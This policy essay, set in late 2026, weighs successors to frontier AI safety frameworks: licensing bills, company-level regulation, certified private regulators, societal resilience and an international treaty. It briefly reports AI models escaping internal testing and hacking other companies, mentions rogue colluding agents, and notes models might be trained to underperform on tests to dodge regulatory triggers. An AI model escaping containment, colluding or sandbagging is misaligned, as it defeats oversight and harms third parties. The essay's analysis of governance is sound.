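In July 2025, the day after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, Leicht admitted in *A Moving Target* that supporters of regulation had no broad programme. If the government asked him for the ideal policy, regardless of whether it could pass, he "would not be able to give a very strong response". He did not know what he would be regulating, because developers kept moving on from the kind of AI that lawmakers were targeting. More than a year later, Dario Amodei told reporters at the White House that how to address AI's risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber,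 Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

Advocates now have more proposals, including three bills in Congress and a draft treaty. Whether any could replace frontier safety frameworks depends partly on what the frameworks fail to explain.

### Four anomalies for frontier safety frameworks

The frameworks assume that a model becomes dangerous mainly when outsiders can use it, that only a few companies can build such a model, that testing it in isolation will reveal the danger, and that the developer will apply its own limits honestly. All four assumptions are now in doubt, some more than others.

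The belief about outsiders weakened most in the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped internal testing and hacked other companies, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reported. A decision about release comes too late to prevent that. Stretching can deal with much of the problem, because developers can assess a model before they test it or use it internally, and keep it off the internet during both. The remaining difficulty is that developers find out what a model can do by testing it, so they have to decide how tightly to contain the test before they know. Laboratories that receive an unfamiliar germ can assume it is highly dangerous until they learn otherwise. Doing the same with AI would take more time, but it would not require a new theory.

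Stretching won't work for capabilities that spread. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects any capability that is expensive now to become about ten times cheaper within a year, as algorithms improve and computing costs fall. If that holds for the cost of building a model with some dangerous ability, then after *t* years the cost is

$$C(t)=C_0\times 10^{-t}$$

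where *C*₀ is the cost today. An ability that costs $100 million now would cost $10 million in a year and $1 million in two. A firm that can just about find $1 million won't have the $500 million in yearly revenue at which most duties in California's law begin. Lawmakers could lower that figure, but they would have to keep lowering it until the law covered university departments.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards, often with very little computation, and the developer usually can't see what people do with the model. A company with a framework can hold back its own model, but it can't control one that somebody else has posted online. Supporters can reply that they only claimed to govern the frontier. Ball also thinks governments should start there, because frontier models give them a preview of what many more people will soon have.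 This is a good defence of frameworks as early warning, but holding back a model may delay a catastrophe by only a year or two.

The evidence on risks among many agents is thinner, and for now these risks are closer to a forecast than an anomaly. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) wrote of developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". Agents could also cause harm without colluding. Two trading agents could each stay within safe limits when tested alone, but cause a crash together if each sells whenever the other does. Among 1,000 different agents there are 499,500 pairs that might interact badly, not counting larger groups. A developer can test its own agents together, but not with a rival's unreleased ones. Stretching therefore works within a company but fails between companies, unless an outside body can examine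 all of their agents. Bank regulators had a similar problem before 2008, when they focused more on whether each bank was sound than on how banks might harm one another.

Politicians have objected most to developers judging their own compliance. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), one of the sponsors of a House bill said, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." Outside auditors are the obvious way to extend the existing frameworks, and the White House accord and Illinois both rely on them. But an auditor who checks whether a company followed its own rules can't object that the rules are too weak. Having officials write the rules and reject models that break them would replace self-regulation rather than extend it.

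### Government licensing

Supporters of licensing think a company should not decide alone to put everyone else at risk of a catastrophe. Under a licensing law, the company would need government permission to release a frontier model, and perhaps to train one or use it internally.

Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe it as a full licensing regime, in which independent organisations evaluate models and the government must approve them before release. They consider the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, stronger still. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before any internal or external use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.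 The MONITOR Act might have done nothing about the escapes of 2026, because it requires approval only before release. The SAFE AI Act would at least require tests early enough, before internal use.

Anthropic has offered lawmakers something much narrower. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Imminence may be the hardest condition to meet. A model that can help design a pathogen could be available for months before anyone tries to use it that way, and to block it, officials would have to argue that the harm was close.

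The strongest objection to licensing is that governments are too slow. Ball doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough, and CAISI, the American testing body, has a very small staff. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If costs fell at Ball's rate, an ability that cost $100 million when Congress passed the law would cost about $3 million by the time most of the rules applied.

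Supporters can answer that the commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately, and that evaluators who work inside a company learn about its models as its own staff do. Britain also showed in 2023 that a government could hire a capable team within months. These points address concerns about speed and expertise better than concerns about the spread of capabilities, since a licensing office can refuse only the models submitted to it. Licensing best explains the anomaly of companies judging their own products. If they can't be neutral about those products, it makes sense that their promises weakened as competition increased.

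### Regulating companies instead of models

Developers now adjust their models almost weekly, and if models begin to learn continuously, there may be no finished product to test. Ball therefore proposes regulating the company, which is easier to identify and lasts longer than any model. Supervisors would look at the company's security, research practices and all its models, including those it never sells.

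On this view, the danger comes from how a few companies operate, and an escape during a test is a failure of the company's controls. Nobody has to determine whether a product had reached the market, a question officials in Brussels are now trying to decide. Of the five candidates, this one explains harm during internal testing most naturally.

It also has some support among Republicans. Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July 2026, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. A developer's duties under the bill would depend on its size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The state laws already use revenue in a similar way, though the duties they impose still concern particular models.

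But a company's size is a poor guide to the danger of its models, as DeepSeek showed by training a capable model for far less than its rivals spent. Ball answers that new and dangerous abilities are most likely to appear at the frontier, where few firms work. He is probably right, but his argument covers only the first company to reach an ability, and companies that reach it later may be more careless. A large company might also move risky research into a small subsidiary, but lawmakers could solve that by counting the whole corporate group.

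### Certified private bodies

Ball's main proposal is to let private organisations regulate AI developers. The government would authorise several of these organisations and oversee their work. A developer could choose one, meet its standards and receive a certificate, which would protect the developer from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Suppose a fraudster uses a certified model to empty people's bank accounts. The victims could still sue the fraudster but not the developer. If the developer had no certificate, the victims could sue it too, and a court would decide whether it was liable.

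The SAFE AI Act would extend developers' liability to unintended actions their models take against third parties. A law could do this and still protect certified developers from claims about a customer's fraud, because the fraud is a different event from an agent breaking into a company on its own initiative.

Competition among certifiers is the weak point, because developers may prefer the most lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before 2008, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities. Ball expects government oversight to keep certifiers from lowering their standards to win business, and hopes competition will lead to better and cheaper ways of checking safety. Anthropic's draft bill would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That would remove the most direct incentive for bias, but an evaluator may still be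 lenient in the hope of being hired again.

This proposal addresses self-judgement without requiring a large public agency, and parts of it are close to being put into practice. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills both rely on independent organisations to verify companies' claims. But the proposal may not be a new paradigm, because Hall's definition of a third-order change requires new goals and Ball deliberately leaves the goals open. Ball compares the proposal to a constitution, which sets out how people should settle disputes without fixing what they should aim for.

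### Assuming that dangerous capabilities will spread

Each of the approaches above depends on finding the developer. ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) warns that capable models are moving onto "edge" devices such as phones and local machines, which weakens the central points of control that threshold rules assume. It concludes that governments should act quickly while frontier AI is still concentrated. Someone more pessimistic could conclude that governments should prepare for it to spread.

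For such a person, the problem is how vulnerable society is to an ability that many people will eventually have. The instruments would include repairing software, checking orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and preparing to make vaccines quickly. The early access for trusted partners in Trump's June order is a small example. Leicht lists "societal resilience" among the useful measures governments could adopt without waiting for a comprehensive policy. Cybersecurity and public health officials are the most likely supporters, and people who favour open models also have a reason to want better defences.

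Ball's rate gives a rough idea of how long defenders would have. For an ability to fall in price from $100 million to $100,000, which a small criminal group might be able to raise, would take

$$t=\log_{10}\left(\frac{100{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000}\right)=3\text{ years}$$

Three years is long enough to repair a great deal of software, provided organisations install the repairs, as many failed to do before WannaCry.

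Critics object that some attacks have no good defence. An engineered pathogen could infect millions of people before anyone had a vaccine, and a society that had prepared for criminals might still be helpless against a superintelligent system. The best reply is to have companies hold back their most dangerous models while everyone else prepares. That is sensible, but it adds to the frameworks without replacing them. Strengthening society's defences would become a rival paradigm only if governments stopped trying to control access and judged their AI policy by how well society could cope.

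### An international agreement

The last candidate is an agreement binding every developer in every country. It would remove the competitive pressure that Anthropic cited when it weakened its promise to hold back unsafe models.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing AI that greatly exceeds human abilities until adequate safeguards exist, which could take decades. It includes draft text and a series of smaller steps leading to the full agreement. It cites experts who put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent, and raises the question of how a government that believed even that figure should respond. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers another text. Its drafters call it illustrative and admit they are not well versed in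 international law.

The idea also has a campaign behind it. Team Human, a movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down, had launched by October 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, want a global agency for AI, because they think the technology is too important to leave to a few companies or powerful states. Such an agency could exist without any limit on development, so their proposal asks much less of governments. (This is Wendy Hall, formerly of Britain's AI Council, not Peter Hall.)

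Opponents doubt that the United States and China would agree, or that either could tell whether the other was cheating. Supporters reply that countries do not need to trust each other if they can check compliance, and that the chips used for large training runs are a natural thing to check. Chatham House mentions chips with a "call-home" function that could track their use, though it says these do not yet exist at scale.

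Even a treaty that countries obeyed would need constant revision. Ball estimates that algorithms improve by about 400 per cent a year, so developers could do several times as much each year under a fixed limit on computation. An agreement meant to last for decades would have to keep lowering its limit or restrict research into better algorithms. A treaty is the only candidate aimed directly at the competition that weakened Anthropic's promise. It could also slow the spread of capabilities if it came into force before dangerous models became cheap to build.

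### How ready the candidates are

According to Hall, a successor needs a worked-out alternative, advocates whom politicians trust, a political party or leader to carry it into office, and a way to become part of government routines. Studies of crises suggest that it also helps to have organisations ready to run the alternative. The scores below are judgements about December 2026, and some are close calls.

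| | Worked-out alternative | Bodies able to run it | Trusted advocates | Political vehicle | Route into routine | Would goals change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Licensing** | Partial | Weak | Partial | Partial | Partial | Yes, if officials refuse models |
| **Regulating companies** | Partial | Partial | Weak | Partial | Strong | Probably not |
| **Certified private bodies** | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong | No |
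| **Assuming spread** | Weak | Strong | Partial | Weak | Partial | Only if it replaces control of access |
| **International agreement** | Strong | Weak | Partial | Weak | Weak | Yes |

The easiest candidates to adopt would change the least. Certified bodies could grow out of audits that companies have already promised, and company regulation out of the state laws. An international agreement has a diagnosis, a clear goal and even draft text, but it lacks an institution to run it and the support of a governing party. Monetarism would have been in roughly the same position in 1975 without the Conservatives.

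Licensing has the best chance of changing goals within the next few years. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, since companies already submit top models for review. But that review is voluntary, and a licence would end companies' freedom to go ahead whatever the result. Licensing scores only partial on ideas because someone still has to define "safe enough", and the SAFE AI Act leaves that to the regulator. A regulator without a clear standard could easily give in when refusing a model became expensive, much as Heath did when unemployment rose.

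No candidate paradigm has strong advocates. Politicians no longer see safety researchers as neutral, and AI companies have an interest in the outcome. Security officials have gained the most authority in both Britain and the United States, which helps licensing and defence. It helps less with an international agreement, because people whose job is to stay ahead of China are unlikely to begin by proposing a joint limit.

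American voters seem more willing than their government to change priorities. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll in which 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation and slightly fewer of competing with China, which is nearly the reverse of the administration's ranking.

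Other surveys had similar results. Half the voters in a September poll thought AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). More than half of voters in another survey opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). A poll for the newsletter *Transformer* found that voters want the next president to support a slowdown.

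The respondents gave these answers without having to choose between human control and a cheaper service or a rising pension fund. They were also about as keen to protect workers, which none of the five candidates would do directly. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that eight in ten supported each aim. A party could therefore respond to the public mood with a jobs programme and leave safety policy unchanged.

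Even so, Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and that few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue. A party could win votes from this discontent and then bring in licensing, much as the Conservatives brought in monetarism after 1979 even though few voters had asked for it. But the party would need to have chosen licensing beforehand.

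### Chatham House's preparations

Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House propose having agreements and emergency powers ready before a crisis, even if governments can't yet agree to use them.

The most ambitious proposal is a set of "off-the-shelf" treaties. Negotiators would settle the main obligations, the wording and the broad approach to enforcement now, but leave difficult questions, such as who pays, until governments were ready to adopt the text. They would write the treaties in modules. If an AI-designed pathogen were used in an attack, for example, countries could adopt the parts on biological weapons without waiting for agreement on autonomous weapons. Existing enforcement bodies would then put the adopted parts into effect.

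The precedent Chatham House cites is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down HFCs, a family of industrial gases. American officials had led the drafting of an amendment years before enough countries supported it. The example is encouraging, but it makes an AI treaty look easier than it would be. Kigali amended the ozone treaty, which already had members, meetings and a record of success, all of which an AI treaty would lack.

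Chatham House also wants governments to agree in advance on "red lines" and on triggers that would automatically activate emergency powers. Once a trigger was met, officials could demand data from companies, temporarily restrict what they do and open channels to other governments. Courts would supervise these powers to prevent abuse. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Schwab, Gomez and colleagues likewise think that well-designed thresholds could identify the incidents that need countries to act together.

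Leicht's objection to laws that take effect only when some condition is met applies here too. If the condition is vague, people will argue about whether it has been met. Developers can try to evade a precise one, for example by training a model to do badly on the relevant test. Politicians also get little credit for a rule that may do nothing for years. His objection has less force for triggers based on harm, because a developer can't do much to disguise a hospital system that has stopped working. But these triggers take effect only after somebody has been hurt.

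An automatic trigger also cannot take effect until officials work out what happened. Chatham House therefore recommends joint investigations, so that several countries can identify a cause together. It also proposes crisis powers for AI safety institutes and rapid-response teams of experts from allied countries. Officials would have private lines to their counterparts abroad, like the hotline between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis, and would practise with simulated emergencies. Companies would build in "circuit breakers" to stop dangerous outputs and "kill switches" to shut systems down.

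Some of this needs no new treaty. The Financial Stability Board, for instance, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. The proposals are easier to accept because none of them commits a government to any of the five candidates. For the same reason, a well-prepared government could respond to a disaster quickly and competently and still have the same goals afterwards.

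### Signs of a shift

A legal power to refuse a model's release would be a new policy instrument. Using that power would be better evidence of new goals, especially when safety conflicted with other aims. Suppose an American company is ready to release a model that has failed a safety test, and a Chinese rival is about to release a similar one. If officials still refused the American release, and stood by that decision when the company's shares fell, they would be ranking safety above the race with China.

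The United States has already come part of the way. In June 2026, the Commerce Department's order on foreign access forced Anthropic to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within days of their release, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing its security concerns. So the government can stop a leading model when it wants to, but it did so here through an export control that lasted less than three weeks. A refusal under a safety law, to protect the public from a model Americans wanted to use, would be much harder to explain as part of the race with China.

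A limit on the speed of AI progress would be an even clearer sign. Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. If it did so and this slowed a company down, the government would have made slower progress an aim of policy, which no major government has yet done with AI. CAISI would also need far more staff to enforce such a limit, so its budget is worth watching.

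Other changes would look dramatic but be weak evidence of a further shift. A new threshold, another name for CAISI or a longer list of companies with auditors would fit the present goals. State laws are a harder case. In June, a bipartisan House draft would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. But the state laws mostly require companies to publish and report information, so leaving them in place would not put safety first.

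If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in the spring of 2027, most of its rules would take effect in the autumn of 2028, around the next presidential election. Companies would have 18 months to ask for a postponement, and a new president could soon appoint the people who apply the rules. If an administration that had campaigned against the law still refused to approve a model under it, that would be stronger evidence of a paradigm shift than the law's passage.
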